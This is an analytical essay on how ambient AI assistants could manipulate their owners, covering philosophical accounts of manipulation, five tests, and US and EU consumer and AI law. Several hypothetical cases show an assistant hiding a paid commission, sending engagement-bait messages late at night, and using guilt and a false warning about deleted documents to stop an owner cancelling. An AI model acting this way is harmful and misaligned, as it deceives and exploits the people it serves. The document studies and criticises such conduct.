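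The same difficulty affects any comparison between heavy and light users, even within a randomized trial, because people choose how much to talk. MIT and OpenAI's four-week trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), tested different ways of talking to a chatbot and different conversation tasks, and measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. The paper cautions that high usage alone can't explain such outcomes, because the person and the chatbot affect each other's behavior.

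These trials may understate the risk from ambient assistants for several reasons. Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, while a vendor could also train a model to persuade. They tested covert argument about public policy, which most people rarely discuss, rather than about shopping, entertainment or bedtime. When researchers did test the effect of a chatbot's memory, it held only a few conversations or a questionnaire, while an ambient assistant could draw on years of mail and appointments.

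The chatbots in these trials also mostly just talked. An assistant that chooses its owner's coffee, music and restaurants can shape tastes without arguing for anything, because people learn to like some of what they try, as some did with Bing in the search engine experiment. If the assistant ordered only from its vendor's partners, the owner would form tastes from a narrow range of experiences.

Other features of the trials probably exaggerate the effects. Researchers paid people to keep talking and, in the covert persuasion trial, required at least ten conversations a week. Outside a study, people who found a chatbot dull or pushy could stop using it. Ibrahim's team deliberately chose topics where agreement could do damage, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. Nearly all the outcomes were measured by survey, and people who have just spent a month with a chatbot at a researcher's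 request may overstate its importance to them.

A vendor may not need to change an owner's preferences at all. An ambient assistant can influence each purchase at the moment of decision, so the vendor's revenue depends little on whether the effect lasts until the next day. Lasting effects matter much more to a political campaign, which may speak to a voter only once, weeks before an election.

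## How can helpful personalization be told from manipulation?

A good assistant also influences its owner at the moment of decision. An assistant that knows its owner gets anxious before flights could use that fact to book an aisle seat and allow an extra half hour at the airport, or to sell travel insurance the owner doesn't need. Both are personalization, which means fitting what an assistant says or does to facts about one owner. Only selling the insurance looks like manipulation, which means influencing a person by getting around or exploiting their judgment.

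Philosophers disagree about how to make that definition more precise. Each of the four main accounts below captures something important but handles at least one common situation poorly.

### Four accounts of manipulation

The most familiar idea is that manipulation is hidden from the person it influences. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. This fits the chatbots that added caveats to unsponsored books, since readers couldn't tell that the caveats were part of a promotion.

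Open pressure is the difficult case for the hidden-influence account. In *(Online) manipulation*, Klenk (2021) discusses an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father considers dangerous. He spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be "sick with fear", and she feels so guilty that she cancels. "Manipulative" seems the natural word for his behavior, even though a defender of the account could reply that Janice knew what he was doing and simply gave in to a bad reason.

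Klenk also objects that if manipulation must be hidden, it stops being manipulation once the target sees through it. That makes the target partly responsible for preventing it, and a vendor could tell owners to be more alert instead of changing its product. Being alert may not be enough to protect them. In the experiment reported in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an AI argued for a preset ranking of options. Participants clearly noticed when it used their personal circumstances to make its case, but their own rankings still moved toward the AI's.

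In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) describes beliefs, desires and emotions as levers with ideal settings. Ideally, people attend to beliefs that are true and relevant, want most what they think they have most reason to do, and feel emotions that suit the situation. Someone acts manipulatively by trying to move another person's levers away from the settings the manipulator thinks are ideal for that person. Noggle compares this to lying, which depends on what the liar believes rather than on what is true.

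On Noggle's account, the same technique can be acceptable in one case and manipulative in another, depending on whether it helps the listener give things the weight they deserve. Someone might describe a famine vividly so that a listener takes it as seriously as it warrants, which Noggle calls "non-rational counselling". Using an equally vivid story to distract the listener from something more important would be manipulative.

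Noggle's account has trouble with sincere influencers. He accepts that a sincere advertiser doesn't manipulate anyone, just as someone who sincerely preaches that the Earth is flat isn't lying, though the advertiser may be doing wrong in other ways. So on his account, a vendor's staff who honestly believed that people were better off talking to their assistant all night could make it as hard to stop using as they liked without manipulating anyone. It is also unclear what, if anything, a language model thinks is ideal for its owner.

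In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk adds the example of a politician who doesn't care about the environment but gives voters good arguments for protecting it because that wins elections. Klenk thinks she has manipulated the voters, even though her arguments give them well-founded beliefs and she isn't trying to distort their desires or emotions.

*Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2015) calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently" engage or appeal to a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. People who discover such an influence often feel betrayed, and with good reason. But they aren't necessarily worse off. For example, a dealer could manipulate someone into buying a car that the buyer ends up loving.

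Sunstein deliberately leaves the word "sufficiently" open, and a great deal depends on it. A passenger who warns the driver of a crash isn't manipulating anyone, though the driver has no time to reflect. A playlist that suits its owner's taste doesn't invite much deliberation either, and few owners would want it to. Sunstein also insists that manipulation must be intentional, which would exclude an assistant that learned manipulative behavior in training without anyone planning it.

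Klenk's own proposal doesn't have this limitation. In his 2021 paper, a manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without caring whether it shows that person any reasons to do so. He first called this careless influence. *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) uses "indifference" instead, because manipulators can plan very carefully. He also replaced the manipulator's intention in his definition with the function of the influence. For example, the function of a hard-to-cancel subscription is to lock customers in, whatever its designers intended.

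This account fits an assistant trained on engagement better than the other three do, but it also covers a lot of harmless behavior. Parents who distract a small child into putting on a coat count as manipulators, and so does a cafeteria director who puts the salad first. Klenk accepts this because he uses "manipulation" as a neutral description, so it takes a further argument to show that any particular case is wrong.

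Philosophers may never agree on a definition of manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation has no clear boundary, only clear examples and cases that resemble them to varying degrees. Barnhill suggests that applied ethicists identify the feature of an influence that people object to and ask whether it is really a problem.

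### Four dimensions for AI systems

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) separates four such features: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. It focuses on systems that manipulate people without their designers wanting them to. For example, a vendor might train an assistant's notification system on whether owners reply.

- Incentives. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would increase its reward in training. Here, a message can make the owner curious, a curious owner is more likely to reply, and replies earn reward. The system therefore has an incentive to make its owner curious. But an incentive doesn't prove manipulation, since a system may have too little data or ability to learn to act on it.

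- Intent. A system has intent, in this sense, if its behavior makes sense as part of a reasoning or planning process aimed at some objective. This doesn't require a conscious mind. One sign would be that when the owner stops answering messages about travel, the system finds another subject that works.

- Covertness. This is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. It is hard to measure, because people may misunderstand the system, and asking whether it influenced them can prompt them to say yes.

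- Harm. An action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Because people change anyway, Carroll and colleagues discuss comparing owners with an estimate of their "natural shifts", meaning how they would have changed without the system.

The paper does not combine the four into a single definition. They are useful for judging an assistant mainly because they cover the vendor's system as well as the owner's experience. An investigator could find a bad incentive in the training setup before the assistant had sent anyone a bad message.

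### Five tests

The accounts and dimensions together suggest five tests. They apply to one influence at a time, because an assistant may recommend restaurants honestly and still manipulate its owner into staying up late.

1. Objective: Whose objective does the fitting serve?
2. Disclosure: Would the influence survive full disclosure?
3. Reasons: Does it work through reasons or through a weakness?
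4. Endorsement: Would the owner endorse it later, judging from a standpoint the assistant did not shape?
5. Refusal: Can the owner refuse or leave cheaply?

An assistant can tailor a suggestion closely to its owner without serving them. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) points out that predicting more accurately what a user will accept doesn't by itself make a personalized system better. An influence should fail the objective test if the vendor's gain changed what the assistant did, but not merely because the vendor benefits, since vendors usually gain something when owners are satisfied.

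The fact that an assistant has to put some option first doesn't make it harmless for the vendor to choose a profitable one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point in answer to a defense of nudges. Passengers in a crowded subway car can't avoid bumping into one another, but that doesn't entitle a man on his way to a job interview to bump a rival candidate out the door.

An influence fails the disclosure test if it depends on the owner not knowing something. A "Sponsored" label is much less than full disclosure. *Annie, Are You Okay?* recommends that an interface show which outcome the AI is promoting, whose objective determines that outcome, which facts about the person it used, and which arguments it emphasized because of them. For a purchase, the owner would also need to know about good alternatives that the assistant left out. An assistant needn't disclose all this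 every time, as long as the influence would still work if it did. Passing the test doesn't rule out manipulation, because an open guilt trip can pass it too.

Under the reasons test, a reason helps show whether a choice is good, while a weakness only makes the owner more likely to give in. The same fact can be either. Anxiety before flights is a reason to leave early for the airport, but a seller who mentions plane crashes is using it as a weakness. An appeal to emotion can pass the test if the emotion suits the situation, as in Noggle's famine example. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* treats adjusting an assistant's tone or reply length as usually safe, but calls for stronger consent and tighter limits when a system uses signs of vulnerability or predictions about someone's emotional state.

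The endorsement test builds on Sunstein's point about betrayal. The owner has to know how the assistant influenced them, since people can't feel betrayed by something they haven't discovered. They should also be rested and informed, as most accounts of reflective preference require. To judge from a standpoint the assistant did not shape, the owner could rely on aims they wrote down beforehand, or wait until they have spent a few weeks without the influence.

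The refusal test is for influence that works by making it unpleasant to say no. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an example in which a doctor makes clear that they will be upset if a patient doesn't take a drug. The patient isn't convinced but takes it anyway, to stay on good terms. An assistant that turned cold after a refusal could have the same effect. It also matters how hard an assistant is to leave, because an owner who would lose years of stored memories by switching is in a weak position to object. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), which is about robots, combines several of these tests. On its account, influence may be ethical if it openly furthers the user's own aims and the user knows enough to turn it down.

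### Four cases

In the first case, an owner wants to get up at 6:30 to run. At 10:15 p.m. the assistant writes that going to bed by 11 would allow seven and a half hours of sleep.

In the second case, an owner asks for a quiet restaurant for an anniversary. Two places would suit them equally well. The assistant suggests the one that pays its vendor a commission, describes it truthfully, and mentions neither the payment nor the other restaurant.

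In the third case, a notification system has been trained to get replies, and its owner tends to answer late at night. At 11:30 p.m. it writes, "I found something odd about your hotel in Lisbon." It doesn't say what it found, and the message could have waited until morning.

In the fourth, an owner has asked the assistant to push them to exercise, even if it has to make them feel bad. One wet evening it writes, "That's twice you've skipped this week. You told me you were tired of giving up on things."

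| Test | Bedtime | Restaurant | Late message | Guilt on request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Disclosure | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Reasons | Pass | Unclear | Fail | Probably fail |
| Endorsement | Probably pass | Unclear | Probably fail | Probably pass |
| Refusal | Pass | Pass | Unclear | Pass if "stop" works |

The bedtime suggestion passes easily, but small changes could make it fail. If the assistant exaggerated the effects of losing sleep, it would fail on disclosure and reasons, even though its aim was still good. If it repeated the advice every five minutes, it would fail on refusal.

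The restaurant is harder to judge, because the owner can say no without any penalty and may enjoy the dinner. Like the buyer who loves the car, they might endorse the dinner but not the way the assistant chose it. The result of the reasons test is unclear, because everything the assistant wrote was true. On Noggle's account, leaving out relevant information is also manipulative. One of his examples is a charity that doesn't mention how much of each donation goes to overhead, including large salaries. A commission is relevant in the same way, because an owner who knew about it might give the recommendation less weight.

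A test based only on harm would miss this case because the two restaurants are equally good. But the assistant would follow the same rule on evenings when the restaurant that pays is worse.

Philosophical accounts disagree about whether the late message is manipulation, because nobody decided to exploit the owner's tiredness. Noggle and Sunstein both require an intention, so on their accounts it may not be manipulation. On Klenk's account it is, because the system chose the wording for its effect and not to give the owner a reason to reply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another option, tracing the manipulation to designers who didn't take enough care to prevent it. An owner can apply the five tests without settling this dispute, since none of them requires proof of intent.

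The late message is an uncertain case for two reasons. Ignoring one message is easy, but ignoring one every night takes effort, so whether the messages pass the refusal test depends on whether a single request would stop them all. A lonely owner might also be glad of the company, so the assistant should ask whether they would like messages at night rather than treat past late replies as permission.

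The tests disagree most about the guilt message. It serves the owner's goal, and the owner knows what the assistant is doing. But it presses on something the owner is sensitive about, and missing two runs may not warrant much guilt. Noggle's account wouldn't count the message as manipulation if the assistant was trying to move the owner toward what it took to be their ideal. Klenk's account would count it as manipulation if the assistant chose guilt only because guilt works, though the message could still be permissible. Sunstein concludes that individual consent can justify manipulation, but transparency alone can't.

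The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case, in which a man uses a manipulative tactic to stop a woman from going back to an abusive partner she has decided to leave. His action seems right on the whole, but it would still have been better to find another way to help her. By the same reasoning, an assistant shouldn't use guilt if a plain reminder would get its owner out the door.

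The owner's permission also has limits. A request for pressure about exercise doesn't allow the assistant to apply pressure about work or to invent a disappointed running partner. The owner must also be able to withdraw permission, but a withdrawal can be hard to tell apart from the resistance that someone who asks for a push expects to feel. The owner and the assistant could agree on a rule beforehand, such as one more push after the first "no" and none after that.

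### When the tests disagree

Judging an influence by how many tests it passes would be a mistake. The restaurant suggestion passes three of the five if the owner enjoyed the dinner and we accept the assistant's true statements as reasons. Yet owners especially need protection from this kind of influence, because they are unlikely ever to find out about it.

It seems better to begin with the objective. If the vendor's gain changed what the assistant did, the influence should also pass the disclosure, reasons and refusal tests, and the owner's later approval shouldn't excuse failing any of them. A vendor could still offer its paid plan through the assistant if it labeled the offer, described the plan accurately and made it easy to say no. The restaurant suggestion and the late message would both be unacceptable.

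If the influence serves the owner's aims, a failure on disclosure or reasons is less serious, and the owner's permission can make up for it. That permission should be specific, given before the influence begins, and easy to withdraw. The guilt message is acceptable under these conditions.

This is stricter than what we expect of ordinary advertisers. Sunstein notes that everyone knows a car company wants to sell cars, and that by convention its advertisements may appeal to more than people's judgment. An assistant offers advice as the owner's helper, so the owner has less reason to be on guard. Noggle argues that any relationship based on mutual trust, respect and a desire to promote the other person's interests includes an implicit agreement not to manipulate. Tarsney goes further in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, arguing that we should hold AI-generated content to stricter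 standards than we ordinarily apply to people.

An assistant should meet a stricter standard than a salesperson in a shop, though a vendor might object. The salesperson visibly works for the shop and doesn't remember years of the customer's private conversations.

Cases with mixed motives will remain difficult. Suppose the restaurant paying the commission was the best one, and the assistant would have chosen it anyway. The suggestion would pass the objective test, but the owner would have no way of knowing that. The vendor should still disclose the commission, because an owner who learned of it later would have good reason to doubt every earlier recommendation.

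### What if the assistant produced the approval?

An assistant could pass the endorsement test by changing what its owner endorses. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls this "preference laundering". Over a long period, a system's objectives become part of what its user wants, and pursuing them can then be defended as serving the user's wishes. The owner who came to prefer late-night chat after two months of it would sincerely approve of it. After several years with an assistant, an owner might have no point of view left that the assistant hadn't influenced.

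But other people shape everyone's preferences too, and if we dismissed every preference that others had shaped, nobody's approval would count. How a preference changed matters more than whether it was influenced. The other four tests can help judge this, because they apply to the influence that changed the preference as well as to the choice that followed.

Suppose two owners have come to love expensive headphones. The first kept asking about sound quality and got honest comparisons, including the advice that a cheap pair would be good enough for podcasts. The second received hundreds of messages about sound quality from a system that had learned that such messages lead to sales. The first owner's approval is good evidence that the assistant served them well, but the second's is much weaker evidence, because the messages served the vendor and might not have worked if the owner had known why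 they were arriving. An investigator could discover this difference from the training objective and the messages, without deciding which owner's taste was authentic.

The owner's earlier aims can also help distinguish personalization from manipulation, but the owner may have rightly outgrown them. Comparing the owner with similar people who never received the messages can show how much the assistant changed the owner, but not whether the change was good.

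An assistant might choose its owner's music honestly for ten years, with every suggestion passing all the tests, and still leave them with narrower tastes than they would otherwise have had. The endorsement test can't show whether this narrowing is a loss. An owner's approval should probably count for less the longer they have relied on one assistant, and for more if they still get suggestions from other people.

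### Is this paternalism?

Another objection is that appealing to what people would want on reflection lets somebody else overrule what they actually choose. Sunstein's case against manipulation rests partly on the idea that choosers know best. *Evaluating Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2025) treats paternalistic coercion, lies and manipulation as similar wrongs because all three displace the choices of the people whose lives are at stake. If the five tests allowed an assistant to override its owner's choices in favor of what the owner would want on reflection, they would permit the wrong they are supposed to detect.

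Critics can wrongly infer manipulation from choices they disapprove of. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sarah Skwire suggests that the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller call some sales practices manipulative because they consider the resulting purchases too irrational to explain in any other way. Someone who disapproved of late nights could similarly conclude that an assistant had manipulated its owner into staying up.

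The tests avoid most of this problem because they restrict the assistant, not the owner, who can still stay up until two or spend $300 on headphones. A reviewer can check whether a message served the vendor, depended on concealment, exploited a weakness or was hard to refuse without deciding when the owner should go to bed. Only the endorsement test concerns what the owner would want on reflection, and the owner decides the answer.

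The objection has more force against an assistant that acts on its prediction of what the owner would want. Suppose it predicts that the runner will regret a late night, so it makes its replies shorter and duller after ten. The aim is the runner's own, and they may well be grateful in the morning. But the method works only if the runner believes that the assistant has run out of interesting things to say, so it fails the disclosure test. The philosopher Massimo Renzo, whom the encyclopedia quotes, argues that even someone who manipulates you toward your own goal is imposing an end on you, because they don't leave you free to choose whether and how to pursue it.

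The assistant could instead write, "It's ten, and you wanted an early night. Shall I stop here?" The drawback of leaving the decision to the owner is that some owners would stay up anyway, and they might sleep less than they would with the dull replies. An owner who prefers the dull replies can ask for them in advance, and the assistant would then be following an instruction rather than guessing what the owner wants.

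## What have regulators punished, and would the rules reach an assistant?

Unlike an owner who objects to a manipulative message, a regulator has to show that a particular law forbids it and that the company was responsible. In the United States, many such cases come from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices and several narrower laws. In the European Union, national authorities and the European Commission share enforcement. Most of these regulators' cases have concerned buttons, charges, recordings and advertising claims, though a few European cases now concern designs that keep people using a service.

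### Unwanted subscriptions and purchases

In the largest case, filed in June 2023, the FTC alleged that Amazon had enrolled people in Prime, its paid membership, without their informed consent. In some cases, the button that completed a purchase did not make clear that it also started a membership. Cancelling took four pages, six clicks and fifteen options, and Amazon named the process "Iliad", after Homer's epic about a long war.

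The FTC argued that charging people without their consent was unfair, and that Amazon had broken the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA). Under that law, a company selling an online subscription that continues until the customer cancels must disclose the terms clearly before taking billing details, get informed consent before charging anyone, and offer a simple way to stop the charges. In September 2025, shortly after the judge ruled that Amazon had taken billing details before disclosing the terms, the company settled without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, add a clear button for declining Prime, and let people cancel easily by the same method they used to join.

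Anyone could count the clicks it took to cancel Amazon Prime through Iliad, the company's cancellation process. An assistant could obstruct a departing owner just as well by asking extra questions, but the number and wording of those questions might differ for every owner. The FTC could also quote Amazon's internal documents, one of which called unwanted subscriptions "an unspoken cancer". If an assistant had learned in training that questions keep subscribers, there might be no such document.

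The FTC's case against Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, concerned what counts as agreeing to a purchase. Players could buy an item by pressing a single button, and some did so by accident while waking the game from sleep mode or trying to preview the item. Epic then locked the accounts of customers who disputed the charges with their card companies. The FTC treated both practices as unfair. In December 2022, Epic agreed to pay $245 million for refunds, to get clear consent before charging anyone, and to stop locking out customers who dispute a charge.

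Telling an assistant that something "sounds nice" is about as weak a form of consent as pressing a button by accident. The face or fingerprint check in ChatGPT Wallet would address that problem. But Epic's players had not meant to buy anything, so the case offers little help to someone whose wish to buy came from the assistant, such as an owner who approves the Halloween costumes that Muse suggested.

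Smaller cases follow the same pattern. *Wiley Consumer Protection Download (August 25, 2026)* (2026), a law firm newsletter, describes a bill payment company that paid $2.1 million over allegations that it hid fees, and a car dealership that paid $4 million over undisclosed fees and add-ons that buyers had not agreed to. In each case, investigators could compare what customers saw with what they paid.

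### Recordings, and a boast about listening

Amazon's Alexa has already led to one large penalty, but it concerned the data Amazon kept rather than anything the assistant said. In May 2023, the FTC and the Justice Department alleged that Amazon had kept children's voice recordings indefinitely by default, and had kept some transcripts even after parents asked for deletion. The agencies said this broke a federal law on children's privacy and was deceptive, because Amazon had told users they could delete their recordings. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million and to stop improving its products with data that people had asked it to delete.

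That last condition matters for any assistant with a memory. An owner who tells Muse to forget something might assume it has also been removed from the vendor's training data. If the vendor promises this and breaks the promise, the FTC already has grounds for a case. But the Alexa order leaves a vendor free to use whatever the owner hasn't deleted, including a record of which arguments the owner tends to give in to.

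In August 2026, the FTC issued orders against Cox Media Group and two other firms over false claims about "Active Listening", a service they had promoted to advertisers as a way to target people using conversations near their devices. The firms paid $930,000. The orders addressed false marketing, so they don't settle what a vendor may do with conversations it actually records, but they give vendors a reason to be careful in sales presentations. A company that tells advertisers its assistant can predict what owners are about to buy, while telling owners that their conversations stay private, is probably deceiving one of the two groups.

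### Europe on companions and addictive design

In 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the American company behind the companion app Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million on more conventional grounds: the company had no valid legal basis for using people's data, an inadequate privacy notice and no effective age checks.

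Data protection law can therefore apply to an assistant because of the data it keeps in memory, whatever the assistant says. But none of the three faults concerned the manipulative replies to farewells that De Freitas and colleagues found in Replika, so a company could correct all three without making its companion any easier to say goodbye to.

The European Commission has looked more directly at engagement, though on social media. In 2024 it investigated a TikTok program that gave people points for tasks such as watching videos, and TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw the program from the EU. In February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design was addictive and broke the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It cited endless scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalized recommendations. The Commission is examining similar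 questions in proceedings against Snapchat (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*).

These cases come closest to the message at ten to eleven, because they don't require anyone to have bought anything. But they rest on a duty to assess and reduce "systemic risks" that applies only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and an assistant that talks to one person in private may not count as a platform or a search engine.

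### An owner tries to cancel

Suppose an owner pays $20 a month for an assistant and tells it to cancel the subscription. The assistant replies that it has enjoyed their talks, that few people know how hard the past year has been for the owner, and that it would be a shame to stop now. When the owner repeats the request, the assistant suggests sleeping on it. The owner gives up and pays another $120 over the next six months.

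In a second version, the assistant also warns that canceling will immediately erase all the owner's documents, although the vendor would keep them on the free plan. This version is much easier for a regulator to deal with because the warning is false.

Under the FTC's long-standing policy, a company deceives people if its claim or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. The warning about the documents is clearly deceptive by this standard. The emotional appeal contains no checkable falsehood, except perhaps the claim that the assistant "enjoyed" something. The FTC could argue that the vendor misled the owner by presenting the assistant as a helper while training it to retain subscribers. That argument would depend on what the vendor had promised and on evidence about the training.

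A practice can be unfair without a false statement. It must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. Small losses can add up to a substantial injury, so if 100,000 owners each paid an unwanted $120, the $12 million total would probably be enough. It's harder to say whether the owners could reasonably have avoided the loss, because the vendor would reply that they only had to say "cancel" a third time. If owners lost sleep instead of money, the FTC would have a weaker case, because its policy is that emotional or other subjective harm doesn't ordinarily make a practice unfair.

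ROSCA may be the American law that best fits this example, since the owner asked twice to stop the charges and they continued. But a vendor with a working "cancel" button in its settings would argue that it had provided the simple method the law requires. In 2023 the FTC proposed a more specific rule, which would have required sellers to ask departing customers whether they wanted to hear a counteroffer before making one. The FTC dropped that requirement from the final rule in 2024, and a federal appeals court struck down the whole rule in 2025.

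California's subscription law covers counteroffers. A business may offer a discount or explain what the customer would lose, but if it does so online, it must display a "click to cancel" button at the same time. An assistant could display the button in a chat window, but it is less clear how a vendor should apply the rule to a spoken conversation, where there is nowhere to put one.

### Platform law and the AI Act

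Article 25 of the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from deceiving or manipulating their users through the design or operation of their interfaces. One of its examples is making a service harder to leave than to join, which resembles Iliad. The Commission cited the article as one of the grounds for fining X €120 million in December 2025. X's blue checkmark suggested that the company had verified an account, when anyone could pay for one.

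Article 25 probably wouldn't apply to the canceled subscription, because it covers only platforms that spread their users' content to the public, which a private assistant doesn't do. It also excludes practices that the EU's consumer and data protection laws already cover. An assistant inside a large marketplace such as Amazon's might count as part of the platform's interface, but that exclusion would still apply.

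The consumer law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, gives the owner a better chance. It bans misleading claims, so it covers the false warning. It also bans aggressive practices, and one factor in judging them is whether the trader made it burdensome for a customer to end a contract. A national authority could apply that to an assistant today, but it would have to argue each case on its facts.

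Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, sounds as though someone wrote it for this situation. To show a violation, a regulator must establish four things:

1. The AI system used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Their aim or effect was to distort behavior materially, by appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision.
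3. The person made a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision caused, or was reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

The first three might be provable. Since the article covers effects as well as aims, a vendor could violate it without meaning to harm anyone, though "purposefully" leaves room for dispute about behavior that emerged in training. The fourth is the main obstacle, because few people would call the loss of $120 significant harm. The outcome could be different if the owner was canceling because the assistant had been encouraging a delusion. Harm to a group also counts, but it is uncertain whether many small losses would be enough.

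The threshold protects ordinary advertising from a penalty of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It also excludes most of the small, repeated losses that an ambient assistant is likely to cause. For example, if an owner overpays by $1.50 eighty times a year, no single decision is large enough to complain about.

### Rules for companions

Several American states have passed laws on companion chatbots. New York's, in force since November 2025, requires operators to respond to signs of suicidal thinking and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human. California's took effect in January 2026. It requires similar safeguards, adds break reminders for users the operator knows are minors, and lets people sue if a violation harms them. An earlier draft of California's bill would have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals, which can encourage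 compulsive use, but legislators removed that provision.

It is unclear whether an ambient assistant counts as a companion under these laws. Both states exempt some software meant for customer service or productivity, but the same assistant may both book trains and listen to its owner's troubles. Even if the laws apply, neither forbids an assistant from talking an adult out of canceling. Washington State's law, passed in 2026 and due to take effect in January 2027, targets simulated loneliness, guilt or distress when someone tries to end a conversation or delete an account, but only if the user is a minor.

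The table below gives the likely result under each law for an adult owner. The results could differ if the assistant ignored more than two requests or the owner was in crisis.

| Law | False warning about documents | Emotional appeal alone |
|---|---|---|
| FTC ban on deception | Covered | Covered only if something misled the owner |
| FTC ban on unfairness | Possibly covered | Possibly covered, but the owner could have insisted |
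| ROSCA | Covered if the owner had no simple way to cancel | Same |
| EU consumer directive of 2005 | Covered | Possibly covered as an aggressive practice |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Covered only with significant harm | Same |
| New York and California companion laws | Not covered | Not covered |

On September 17, 2026, the European Commission proposed the KIDS Act. *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) describes it as a move from regulating what AI says to regulating how companies design it to interact. The Act would bar AI companions and general chatbots open to minors from simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, they also could not reuse what a child had told them in earlier conversations, except where safety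 required it.

The restriction on memory would remove one of the four defining features of an ambient assistant from children's versions. The evidence for this restriction is mixed, since repeated contact seemed to matter more than memory in the trials described earlier. Roeingh also notes that memory can protect a child who mentioned suicidal thoughts the night before, which is presumably one reason for the safety exception.

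### The Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's next proposal, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), would cover adults too. Published on November 11 as COM(2026) 1100, it would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that applies directly in all 27 member states, and add new rules for digital markets. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, still have to agree on a text, and the rules would apply 12 months after that text enters into force. According to a timetable cited alongside expert comments by Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026) in *Digitalregeln*, the rules would be fully binding by 2030 at the latest.

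Article 10 would ban interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the wording resembles Article 25 of the Digital Services Act but applies to every trader with an online interface. A vendor could no longer avoid such a ban by showing that its assistant isn't a platform.

An annex lists ten dark patterns that would always be illegal, and the Commission could add to the list without a new law. Stanciuc's examples include false claims of low stock, pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) mentions fake notifications, deliberately complicated ways to refuse, and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision.

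The ban on repeated attempts fits the canceled subscription well, because the owner had made a decision and the assistant tried twice to change it. The vendor might argue that the ban covers how a company designs its screens, not replies an assistant improvises, but that looks weak because Article 10 also covers how a trader operates an interface. A single skillful appeal would not be "repeated", however, so a vendor might train its assistant to make just one. The authorities would then have to rely on the general ban and show that the appeal was manipulative.

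Other articles would also help the owner. Stanciuc reports that people could cancel online in a few clicks and would keep a right to reach a human. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that Article 29 would forbid any conduct that undermines the new digital rules. This ban might apply to an assistant that talks its owner out of using a control the law requires.

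### An off switch for engagement

Article 17 of the proposal would also require services to let people turn off features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, endless scrolling, streaks and certain AI interactions. According to a Chinese report on the leaked draft, 东方财富网's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), the AI part covers systems that use simulated relationships to prolong contact. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the KIDS Act and this proposal are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

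According to Stanciuc, the off switch would cover features that a company designed to encourage compulsive use and features that it could reasonably foresee would encourage it. The second group can include behavior that nobody planned. A vendor that trained its notifications on replies might never have meant to keep owners awake, but it could easily have foreseen that result.

Sibony and colleagues add that the proposal confirms an existing interpretation of consumer law, under which continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision". An unfair practice that affects such a decision can be illegal even if no money changes hands. In the bedtime example, the owner's choice to keep talking until one o'clock could therefore fall under consumer law.

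### Agents that buy

Article 26 covers software that can make contracts for a consumer. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), by lawyers at William Fry, explains that the rule would apply both to a retailer's own assistant and to an independent one that buys from many shops. On first use, the owner would have to choose whether to confirm every contract, only those that meet criteria such as a price limit, or none, and could change this choice at any time.

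The most important clause concerns conflicts of interest. If the vendor is paid for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest involving the merchant, the assistant would have to disclose this and get the owner's confirmation, even if the owner had told it to buy without asking. For example, a subscription-funded assistant could order coffee on its own, but it would have to ask first if it earned a commission on the coffee. Legal 500 likens the clause to a duty of loyalty.

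This would give vendors a commercial reason to avoid commissions, because owners who want an assistant that works unsupervised would prefer one without conflicts of interest. Disclosure may achieve less, since labels hardly changed what people chose in the book experiment. Confirmation also doesn't address the products that the assistant left out. The clause covers payment for proposing a contract, so it might not apply if a streaming service paid the vendor to discourage owners from cancelling existing contracts. Those owners might have to rely on Article 10.

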